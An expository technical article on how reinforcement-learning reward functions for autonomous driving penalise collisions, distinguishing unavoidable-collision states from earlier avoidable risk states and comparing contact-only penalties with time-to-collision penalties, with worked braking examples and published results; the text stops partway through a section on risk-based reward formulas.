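# Imminent collisions and earlier risk states in the safety specification of learned driving policies

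## Crashes, unavoidable crashes and avoidable risk

A learned driving policy is a rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what a car observes to how hard it brakes, accelerates or steers. Engineers who train such a policy by reinforcement learning write a reward function rather than the rule itself. The function gives a number at each time step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the sum of those numbers. The safety specification is the part of this setup that expresses the requirement not to crash. It may be a penalty in the reward, a condition that every action has to meet, or a learned estimate of danger.

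Contact between two vehicles is easy to detect in a simulator, but the driving that caused the crash happens earlier. For the last second or so before contact, the car may be too fast and too close for any manoeuvre to prevent the crash. Before that, there is usually a period when the car could still stop in time but will crash if it keeps driving the same way. A safety specification has to treat these two periods differently, and the literature on learned driving does not always distinguish them.

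### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each time step the car is in a state: its own position, speed and heading, and those of everything around it. The policy picks an action, the physics of the car and the traffic produce the next state, and the reward function gives its number. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the value function, the quantity that training maximises, as a discounted sum:

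V^π(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards it collects from state s₀ onwards, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more for every step of delay. Where the traffic behaves randomly, the value is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes. The superscript π shows that the value depends on the policy, so the same state can have a low value under one policy and a high value under another.

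Two recent reward functions illustrate how collisions are penalised. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from recorded data, uses steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward two seconds away keeps about 82 per cent of its weight and one ten seconds away keeps about 37 per cent. It scores driving in chunks of 32 steps, which normally earn reward for progress along the route, scaled down for faults such as poor lane-keeping or discomfort. If the car collides during a chunk, or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole chunk returns −5 and no later reward counts. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give their simulated cars 0.25 for each waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient they draw at random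 between 0 and 1. If C is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the drive, so the car earns no further reward.

Many reward functions include penalties that apply before any contact occurs. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists penalties for a short time to collision and moderate penalties when a pedestrian enters a buffer zone. Whether such a penalty is a good idea depends on the kind of state it applies to.

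### Three kinds of state

A collision state is one in which contact has occurred. The engineer specifies the set of these states directly, and it can include more than vehicles physically touching, as the half-metre rule in *Beyond Policy Support* shows.

A car can be in an inevitable collision state before a crash occurs. Thierry Fraichard and H. Asama presented the idea in a 2003 conference paper and then in a journal article, *Inevitable collision states* (2004). They define it as a state from which the system eventually collides with an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The definition covers fixed and moving obstacles and accounts for the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, so whether a state qualifies depends on speed and braking power as well as position. They write that a robot should never find itself in such a state, for its own safety.

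Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, restate the definition in symbols. Let ũ be a complete plan of control inputs from now on, A(ũ(t)) the space that the robot occupies at time t if it follows that plan, and Bᵢ(t) the space that obstacle i occupies at the same time. The state is an inevitable-collision state if and only if

∀ũ ∃t ∃i : A(ũ(t)) ∩ Bᵢ(t) ≠ ∅

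In words, for every plan there is a moment at which the vehicle overlaps an obstacle. The order of the quantifiers matters because the moment and the obstacle can differ between plans. If braking would hit the lorry ahead and swerving would hit the barrier, at a different time and speed, the state still qualifies as long as every other plan also leads to a collision.

The concept has other names. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook on motion planning, Steven LaValle uses the title phrase for the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable. His example is a robotic vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h. He notes that the region is hardly larger than the obstacles at very low speed and grows as the speed rises. He also points out that a car stuck in a dead-end alley, unable to reverse, is outside the region as long as it can stop.

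The usual term in work on safe reinforcement learning is "irrecoverable". *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state viable if some policy, started there, never reaches an unsafe state, and irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but also not viable. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word and gives the example of a fast car on a slippery road that hits the obstacle in front of it despite full braking. A few papers use "supercritical" instead. If "unsafe" means "in contact", all these terms refer to the same states. Tan and colleagues also point out that the unsafe states and the dynamics together uniquely determine the irrecoverable states.

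A precursor state is one from which a crash can still be avoided but will happen, or is likely to, under the current policy. Such states have no settled name, but the theory covers them. Yang and colleagues distinguish the feasible region of a policy, the states from which that policy stays safe forever, from the maximum feasible region, the states from which at least one policy does. A policy's own region always lies within the maximum one, and its precursor states are those in the maximum region but outside its own. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, makes the same distinction using the term "endlessly feasible region". Yang and colleagues require a safe policy's region to equal the maximum one. Such a policy would have no precursor states, but the set of inevitable-collision states would not change.

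### Two readings of "will lead to a collision"

The sentence "this state will lead to a collision" can mean that a collision will happen whatever the car does, or that it will happen if the car keeps following its current policy. Authors use it in both senses, often without saying which they mean.

Fraichard writes in the magazine *ERCIM News* that once a vehicle reaches an inevitable-collision state, it will collide whatever action it takes. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, presents collisions that follow from one way of driving. The benchmark inserts pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded driving scenes, placing each object so that the car would hit it within a set time if it kept driving as it did in the recording. It then tests whether a model finds a better way to drive.

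Time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, also belongs with the conditional reading. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to a 1972 paper by Hayward and calls it the most used measure of its kind. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* that the calculation assumes both vehicles keep their present speed and heading. This is in effect a policy of never reacting. A TTC of 1.5 seconds means the vehicles will collide in 1.5 seconds if nobody reacts, but it doesn't indicate whether anybody could prevent the collision.

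Yan and colleagues put both readings on one timeline. The period just before contact is one in which no evasive manoeuvre by the car can prevent the collision. The period before that is unsafe in a weaker sense, because the collision may become unavoidable unless somebody brakes hard or changes lanes. They find the boundary after the trip by taking the other vehicles' recorded paths as given and searching for any path the car could have taken, within the limits of its tyres' grip, to avoid the collision. They applied this to a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a car entered without giving way. Two measures that allow for evasive manoeuvres raised an alarm 0.7 and 0.5 seconds before the crash became unavoidable. TTC raised none, because the entering car did not count as the vehicle ahead. A single crash is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that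 a collision can become unavoidable without TTC ever registering one as imminent.

Learned values have the same ambiguity. Tan and colleagues study a reward of 1 for every step without a failure and 0 at the failure, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the best policy survives for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A state from which even the best policy lasts only ten steps is worth (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.6. These values clearly separate recoverable from irrecoverable states, but they assume the best possible policy. If the current network lasts only ten steps from a state that a good driver would survive for ever, the state's value under that network is also about 9.6. An engineer who has only that value cannot tell whether the failure is unavoidable or results from bad driving.

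### A car and a stationary obstacle

For example, a car approaches a stalled lorry on a straight road, with no room to steer round it. The car can brake at 8 m/s², the value that Yan and colleagues and Theodoridis and colleagues both use for hard braking. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with deceleration a. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 400/16 = 25 metres.

Suppose the gap is 60 metres. The car has 35 metres to spare, so it stops short of the lorry if it starts to brake fully within 1.75 seconds. At a gap of 30 metres, the crash is still avoidable, but the car has only 5 metres to spare and must start braking fully within 0.25 seconds. A delay of half a second would use up 10 metres. At 20 metres, the crash is unavoidable. Even if the car brakes fully from that instant, it hits the lorry at √(v² − 2ad), where d is the gap. This is √(400 − 320), or about 9 m/s.

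*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines a measure of this margin called time to brake, the latest moment, counted from now, at which braking still averts the collision. By convention it is −∞ when no such moment remains. For the three gaps it is 1.75 seconds, 0.25 seconds and −∞. The review also defines time to react, the largest such margin over a set of manoeuvres, for instance braking, steering and hard acceleration. On a road with room to swerve, the collision might therefore be avoidable even from the 20-metre state. The example is also simple because the lorry is stationary. Althoff and colleagues observe that when the future behaviour of the obstacles is unknown, one cannot decide whether a state is an inevitable-collision state.

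The calculation so far has not involved a policy. Suppose two networks drive the same road with the same brakes, both starting 60 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. One brakes fully when the gap reaches 30 metres and stops five metres short of the lorry. The other waits until 20 metres and hits it at 9 m/s. The 60-metre state is therefore a precursor state for the late braker but harmless for the early braker. From the 20-metre state, a crash is inevitable for both.

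The example also shows why "imminent", which only means close in time, should not be used to mean "inevitable". The table also includes a very fast car and a slow one.

| Speed | Gap | TTC | Stopping distance | Can braking avert the crash? | Lowest possible impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 3.0 s | 25 m | yes, if it starts within 1.75 s | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 1.5 s | 25 m | yes, if it starts within 0.25 s | 0 |
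| 20 m/s | 20 m | 1.0 s | 25 m | no | 8.9 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 90 m | 2.25 s | 100 m | no | 12.6 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 8 m | 0.8 s | 6.25 m | yes, if it starts within about 0.18 s | 0 |

A car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 8 metres can still stop, although contact is less than a second away, whereas at 40 m/s with a gap of 90 metres contact is already unavoidable more than two seconds ahead. This is because the TTC at the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable contact increases in proportion to speed. At that boundary the gap equals the stopping distance, v²/(2a), so the TTC is v/(2a). With a deceleration of 8 m/s², this is 0.625 seconds at 10 m/s, 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 40 m/s.

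No single TTC threshold can therefore mark the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. Yan and colleagues treat a TTC below 1 second as an alarm in their case studies, and they cite other work that uses 1.5 seconds. Against a stationary obstacle, with these brakes, an alarm at 1 second comes too late for any car above 16 m/s (58 km/h), and one at 1.5 seconds comes too late above 24 m/s (86 km/h). Behind a vehicle moving at a steady speed, these limits apply to the closing speed instead, so the same thresholds are adequate at higher car speeds. LaValle's more extreme example of a crash that is certain but not imminent is a small aeroplane that has flown into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane may still fly some distance, but if no action can save it, the whole cave belongs to the region of inevitable collision, as does every state outside the cave from which the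 plane cannot avoid entering.

Current driving models do badly in the opposite case, when hazards are imminent and avoidable. In the *ReactBench-AD* scenes, the car travels at 5 to 40 km/h and the inserted object stands in its path, or steps into it, half a second to two seconds ahead. At 40 km/h the boundary TTC is about 0.7 seconds, so braking can be too late only when the object is half a second ahead and the car is travelling faster than roughly 29 km/h. The six models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, all built on large vision-language or video-generation models, nevertheless failed to avoid the object in most cases. In the best result, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62 per cent of the planned trajectories were still unsafe. Excluding the samples in which even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision barely changed the models' improvement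 in safety score. The true crash rates may be lower, because the benchmark scores only one four-second plan per scene and does not count braking that a model would have started in its next plan.

Further training of one of the models, ReCogDrive, illustrates a precursor state. Theodoridis and colleagues trained it briefly on edited scenes, and it learned to brake hard, including for objects that were not in the training scenes. Scenes that had led to a crash before this training no longer did, although the distances and the brakes were the same.

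### What a decision can still change

The choice of action determines whether there is a crash in a precursor state, but only how severe the crash is in an inevitable-collision state. The difference in severity can be large. From 20 metres away at 20 m/s, the car hits the lorry at 9 m/s if it brakes fully and at 20 m/s, with five times the energy, if it does not brake. *Emergency Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Using Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes a controller that looks for a safe path and, if the collision is inevitable, tries to protect the part of the vehicle where people sit. Better driving will not eliminate inevitable-collision states. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) argues that even a perfectly functioning automated vehicle cannot avoid every collision, because it shares the road with human drivers, animals and debris.

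A policy learns to soften an unavoidable crash only if the reward function penalizes gentler impacts less. *Beyond Policy Support* assigns a flat −5 whether the policy hits the lorry at 9 m/s or 20 m/s. The penalty that Sisask et al. use is about 1.9C at 9 m/s and 3C at 20 m/s, so braking reduces the penalty even when it cannot prevent contact.

To learn avoidance, a policy needs experience from earlier states. *Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019) describes a method that, after a simulated accident, goes back through the last frames to find the final state from which an expert collision-avoidance algorithm could still have escaped. It computes collision-free trajectories from the states up to that point. The cut-off depends on the expert algorithm. A more skilful one might have escaped from a later frame, so the accident may still have been avoidable from some of the discarded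 states.

Precursors are also awkward to penalise through a reward, which is ordinarily a fixed function of states and actions. Whether a collision is inevitable from a given state depends on the car's dynamics and the obstacles, so a designer could in principle write the set of such states into the reward once, although LaValle knows of no practical way to determine it accurately. Whether a state is a precursor depends on the policy, which changes with every training update. The 60-metre state should be penalised while the network brakes late but not once it brakes early, and no fixed function of speed and gap can do both. A designer can put a stand-in such as TTC into the reward, but it will penalise the same states whichever network is driving. Alternatively, the designer can penalise only contact and rely on the value function, which does change with the policy, to carry that penalty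 back to the decisions that caused the contact.

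## The case for penalising only the collision

An engineer who penalises only contact has to define a collision but not a dangerous gap, because training also lowers the value of the states that lead to a crash. When a policy crashes, the penalty lowers the value of the state just before contact, then of the state before that, and so on back along the drive, including states from which another action would still have avoided the crash.

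Suppose the two networks approaching the stalled lorry each face a single 30-point penalty for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second. The network that brakes at 20 metres hits the lorry about 3.4 seconds, or 34 steps, after it passes the 60-metre state, so the penalty lowers that state's value by 30 × 0.99³⁴, or about 21 points. The network that brakes at 30 metres doesn't crash, so under that network the penalty doesn't lower the state's value at all. When training turns a late braker into an early one, the penalty's effect on the 60-metre state disappears without any change to the reward function.

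### Outcomes rather than methods

Penalising only the collision follows a rule that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, take from the standard textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig advise designers to base a performance measure on what they want to happen in the world rather than on how they think the system should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give nearly the same advice in their reinforcement learning textbook, and add that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the initial policy or value function. Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and ask designers to justify any exception.

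A crash is an outcome, whereas a short following distance is a way of driving that often comes before one. Adding a reward term for following distance is reward shaping, which means adding terms that guide behaviour to the terms that measure the result. Such terms reward or penalise behaviour whether or not the driving is good. Knox and colleagues give the example of a published reward function that penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another team trained a racing car with a reward for staying near the centre of the track, and acknowledged that the car stayed there when a better line was available.

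Legitimate reward terms can conflict with safety too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues defend the fuel penalty because fuel is a real cost. If the designer has weighted it correctly, the benefit of avoiding a collision far outweighs it, and the designer would accept any trade the policy makes. A reward for lane position is different, because nobody wants to trade collisions for a better position. Shaping may also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning. Some methods, such as potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the best policies unchanged.

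### How large the penalty has to be

Discounting can undermine this approach. The crash comes after the decision that caused it, so discounting reduces the penalty's weight in that decision, while the car collects reward for progress until it crashes. If the penalty is too small, driving on at full speed and crashing gives a higher return than stopping.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty rules this out. The engineer specifies the unsafe states, here the collision states, and nothing else. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max at each step. Once the car reaches an unsafe state it stays there and receives −C at every step for ever. The lemma needs one assumption about the world: from any inevitable-collision state, contact follows within H* steps, whatever the car does. If

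C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

then every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one, where an unsafe action is one that leads to a collision state or an inevitable-collision state.

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the car earns at most r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever:

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ)

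After a safe action, the car can stay safe forever, so the best policy earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second and solving for C gives the bound.

For a car, H* depends on braking time because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. At 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², that is 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps at ten steps a second. If full braking cannot prevent contact with the lorry, contact comes within those 25 steps. The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, with a row for a car at 40 m/s, which takes twice as long to stop. A penalty of C at every step for ever is equivalent to a one-off penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of contact, which the last column gives.

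| Speed | H* | Discount factor | C must exceed | As a one-off penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 25 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 20 m/s | 25 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 129 |
| 40 m/s | 50 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 40 m/s | 50 | 0.9 | 193 | 1,930 |

A strict count adds the step on which the car takes the fatal action to the H* steps, which raises the first two values of C to about 0.30 and 14.5 but doesn't change the conclusion. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that earns the maximum reward forever collects 100 points, and a penalty of less than a third of that is enough. With a factor of 0.9, it collects only 10 points, and the penalty has to be about thirteen times that. The approach therefore depends on a discount factor that gives the policy a horizon at least as long as its stopping time. With such a factor, a penalty at contact is enough to make braking in time better than braking too late,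 and the engineer doesn't have to work out which states are inevitable-collision states.

The lemma's guarantee is limited in two ways. It ranks actions by their value under the best possible driving afterwards, and a network halfway through training has only a rough estimate of that value. It also provides no incentive to keep a margin. A policy that drives at 20 m/s until the gap is barely more than 25 metres and then brakes fully takes only safe actions, and if the reward is for speed it may well be the best policy. Such a policy never crashes in the lemma's deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but it would crash on a wet patch of road.

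In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline a version for random dynamics. An action is acceptable there if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, with the best driving afterwards, is below some threshold p. The new bound on C divides by qγ^H − p, where q is the minimum chance that an unacceptable action leads to a violation within H steps. The derivation works only if this divisor is positive. But they note that q cannot exceed p, which makes the divisor negative, so no penalty meets the condition. This is because one action may carry a risk just under p and another a risk just over it, and the penalty needed to separate them grows without limit as the two risks get closer.

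### The test on walking robots

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, on the lemma. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then uses these networks to simulate the policy for ten steps at a time, starting from states the robot has visited. The simulated steps make up ninety per cent of the policy's training data, so the policy can learn from many violations that never happened. The algorithm computes C from the lemma, using the smallest and largest rewards seen so far.

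They tested it on four simulated robots, the hopper, half-cheetah, ant and humanoid, all rewarded for moving forward. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They compared their algorithm with the same method without a penalty and with four earlier safe-learning algorithms. They ran each algorithm five times with a discount factor of 0.99. They report performance similar to or better than that of the earlier algorithms "with a fraction of the violations", but they present this as curves, without a table of counts. When they set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower learning.

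These robots move with no traffic around them, so the experiments provide little evidence about cars. The proof also doesn't fully cover the algorithm, because it requires the value function to be computed from the worst of the predicted next states. The algorithm uses the average instead, because Thomas and colleagues found that using the worst case made learning too cautious.

### The crash rate that a penalty allows

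On a real road every drive carries some risk, so the size of the penalty does more than separate safe actions from unsafe ones. It also sets how many crashes a given amount of progress is worth. Knox and colleagues measure this with three drives: a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They look for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked earn the same total reward G on average:

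G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

At this indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so the distance driven per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

In one example, a ten-kilometre trip earns 100 points spread evenly along the route, a crash loses 200 points, and staying parked earns nothing. A drive that crashes halfway scores 50 − 200 = −150 points. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when p, the probability of finishing without a crash, is 150/250, or 0.6. That equals one crash every (0.6/0.4 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 kilometres, so a policy that crashes every 21 kilometres scores higher than one that never leaves the car park. Whenever a parked car earns nothing and progress earns points evenly, this break-even distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre,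 here 200/10.

The penalties from the lemma are far too small by this test. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers two metres per step, so at 1 point per step it earns 500 points per kilometre. With a penalty of 29 points, driving and parking score equally when the car crashes about once every 60 metres. With a penalty of 129 points, they score equally at about one crash every 260 metres. For comparison, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. For driving and parking to score equally at that crash rate, the penalty would have to exceed 400 million points.

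The two calculations are consistent because they make different assumptions. In the lemma, the car always has an action that is certain to be safe, so the best policy never crashes and any penalty above the bound is large enough. Knox and colleagues consider a car that can only choose between staying parked and taking a risk. Traffic is closer to their case, and a penalty large enough for the lemma may be far too small for it.

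### What published reward functions allowed

Knox and colleagues applied the test to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They used eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

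| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | terms for ways of driving, with no argument that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference orderings | a worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference points | a break-even crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 reward functions |
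| Learnable loopholes | bad habits for which the reward pays | none catastrophic; the racing car is a mild case |
| Missing attributes | outcomes that the reward leaves out | no count |
| Redundant attributes | outcomes that the reward includes twice | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | adjusting the reward until the policy looks right | all 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
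| Incomplete description | no statement of the reward, discount factor, end conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues could calculate the total rewards for nine of the ten papers they examined closely. In seven, a drive that ended in a crash earned more than staying parked. In the other two, staying parked earned more. But even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for American drivers of that age by 37, to account for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more.

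Some of this evidence is uncertain. Deciding what counts as shaping involves judgement, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, and they say it should not be held to the standards of real roads. They also ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But a 2,000-fold gap is far too large for these details to explain.

The survey supports the textbook rule in one respect, because none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was harmless. But the survey undermines the assumption that existing collision penalties are large enough to work on their own. The usual reason for keeping them small is that, under a large penalty, a policy that still drives badly can correctly learn that it does better by not driving, and then it never moves. Huge, rare penalties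 also make the training signal noisy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They propose setting the true value by measuring everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which would give the designer a figure for fatal crashes from outside the training process.

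### CaRL: a small penalty and a lost journey

A reward function needs something besides the collision penalty, or the best policy is to stay still. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes a 2023 system whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. It learned to move because it was also trained to imitate human drivers, and because the cars around it replayed recorded trajectories and would hit it if it stayed still. The simplest workable reward therefore combines a penalty for crashing with a reward for progress. Early researchers succeeded with such rewards only on roads without other traffic. When other cars were present, they found the signal too sparse to learn from and added shaping terms.

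Jaeger and colleagues went back to a simple reward. At each time step it is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit or a limit on uncomfortable driving. A collision ends the drive, and T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for everything else. The whole route is worth 100 points.

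This reward function fails the ordering test of Knox and colleagues, because a drive that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small on purpose, so that training doesn't punish a beginner for setting off. A competent policy is deterred mainly by the loss of the remaining journey. If it crashes at the halfway point, it loses 51 points, 50 of them for the undriven half of the route. The loss shrinks towards the end, to only 6 points with 5 per cent of the route left. The problem was extreme in the nuPlan simulator, which runs for a fixed 15 seconds, because a car that had finished its route had no remaining route points to lose. There Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every further moment without an infraction.

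"CaRL: Learning Scalable Planning Policies with Simple Rewards" compares its reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving policy trained in CARLA. Roach's reward encourages the car to match a speed, position and heading that hand-written rules consider right. The comparison uses CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. Some of the Roach policies learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward for correct speed and the light would soon be red again.

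| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (shaped) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward did better with small batches, as earlier researchers had found, but with large ones it got stuck on policies that barely drove. The best results for the two rewards differ by only four points, which is within the spread between training runs, so the simple reward is hardly better in itself. But it kept working as training grew. With 300 million samples, 30 times as many as earlier work had used, its score rose to 64. Collisions with vehicles fell to 0.36 in the benchmark's units, against 2.42 for Roach, and collisions with pedestrians to 0.01, against 0.45. Roach trained on 10 million samples, so the differences reflect both the reward and the amount of training.

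A planner built from hand-written rules, PDM-Lite, still had half as many vehicle collisions as CaRL, at 0.18. It drives more slowly, and it receives information about each test scenario that no real car would have. In one of CaRL's two main types of failure, other cars hit it from behind when another vehicle runs a red light. These results come from simulation, at speeds of up to 80 km/h, with perfect knowledge of the surroundings and on maps that also appeared in training. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that the choice of algorithm matters. Theirs adds up the rewards over a stretch of driving, whereas Q-learning passes values back one step at a time and may have more trouble with a reward that provides so little feedback along the way.

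### GIGAFLOW: 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues relied much more on experience. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share each map, and one network controls all of them, a method known as self-play. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

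Gigaflow's reward function, which its developers call minimalistic, contains much more than a collision penalty. It rewards reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, and driving centred in the lane and aligned with it, and it penalises running red lights and stop signs and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. By the standards of Knox and colleagues, the lane terms are shaping. But no term measures following distance or time to collision, so the policy has to learn about dangerous gaps from their consequences. *Pictura* (2026), a later simulator that follows Gigaflow's design, similarly rewards reaching waypoints and goals, and penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing the stop line on red and other infractions.

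The trained value network is the most direct evidence that a penalty at contact can lower the value assigned to earlier states. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a car at every possible position on a stretch of road and recorded the network's value for each. Values were low where the car was taking a corner too fast and where its speed relative to another vehicle made a collision imminent. Around a vehicle moving at 36 km/h, the low values were in front of the vehicle when the car was stationary and shifted behind it as the car's speed rose. Nobody had specified these zones in advance. The map doesn't show in which low-value states a crash was already unavoidable, and the network needed a lot of training. After 100 million simulated steps, cars in a test with blocked lanes still left the road and crashed, and they all got through reliably only after 100 billion.

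In a long test, the cars averaged more than three million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road (Sisask et al.). That is over three times the American average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and more than a hundred times the 24,800 kilometres per crash that one study found for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same network. The researchers had also set all of them to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances and let the cars react more often than in training.

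The results in other simulators are less impressive. On nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and judged none to be its fault: nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran a red light. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of these avoidable and its own fault. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the policy drove under about 4,400 kilometres in total and had at least one avoidable crash per 900 kilometres or so. Five crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and the scenarios include merges and unprotected turns, but the distance per crash is still far below three million kilometres. The judgement about fault is also the researchers' own.

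The record also depends on more than the reward. Sisask et al. tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, but their policies performed worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies trained by self-play without human data in traffic that follows a simple rule-based driver model. Their at-fault collision rate was 42.8 per cent with ten training maps and 3.8 per cent with 50,000. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests whether more self-play alone makes such policies safe among unfamiliar drivers. It compares a simple and a more complex reward over 100 billion steps of self-play. Under both, a gap remained between the at-fault collision rate in rule-based traffic and the rate among copies of the policy, and it was wider under the complex reward.

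*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits Gigaflow with overcoming this by randomising the weights of the reward terms for each car, so that every policy has to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers. The network receives its own reward weights as an input, so the engineer doesn't have to set the collision penalty before training, but still has to choose it before the policy drives.

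## The case for penalising risk before the collision

Gigaflow's cars needed billions of simulated steps to learn which gaps are dangerous, because a penalty at contact gives a policy feedback only when it crashes. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a reward scores a drive that nearly ends in a collision the same as one that keeps well clear, so the policy receives no penalty on that drive for the actions that led to the near miss.

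Suppose a car that passes cyclists at half a metre hits one in every 1,000 passes, and a car that passes at a metre and a half hits none. The value function can in principle reflect this difference because it averages over outcomes, including the crashes. But 999 of every 1,000 close passes earn the same reward as a wide one. With a 30-point collision penalty, the average difference is 0.03 points per pass, which random variation in the rest of the drive easily hides. A larger collision penalty would increase that difference but would still apply to only one close pass in 1,000. A half-point penalty for every close pass gives the policy feedback each time, even when there is no crash.

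### The formulas in use

The review sorts the safety terms in published rewards by how much they depend on contact. The simplest subtracts a constant when the car crashes. Some designers vary the constant with the kind of road user hit, or with the damage, which is easy to obtain in a simulator and very hard to obtain on a road. One reward multiplies the penalty by (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed at impact. All of these are zero until the crash. A few publications add a penalty for near collisions, and others use a continuous measure of risk. The usual form with time to collision is

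r = −f(TTC) if TTC < t, and 0 otherwise

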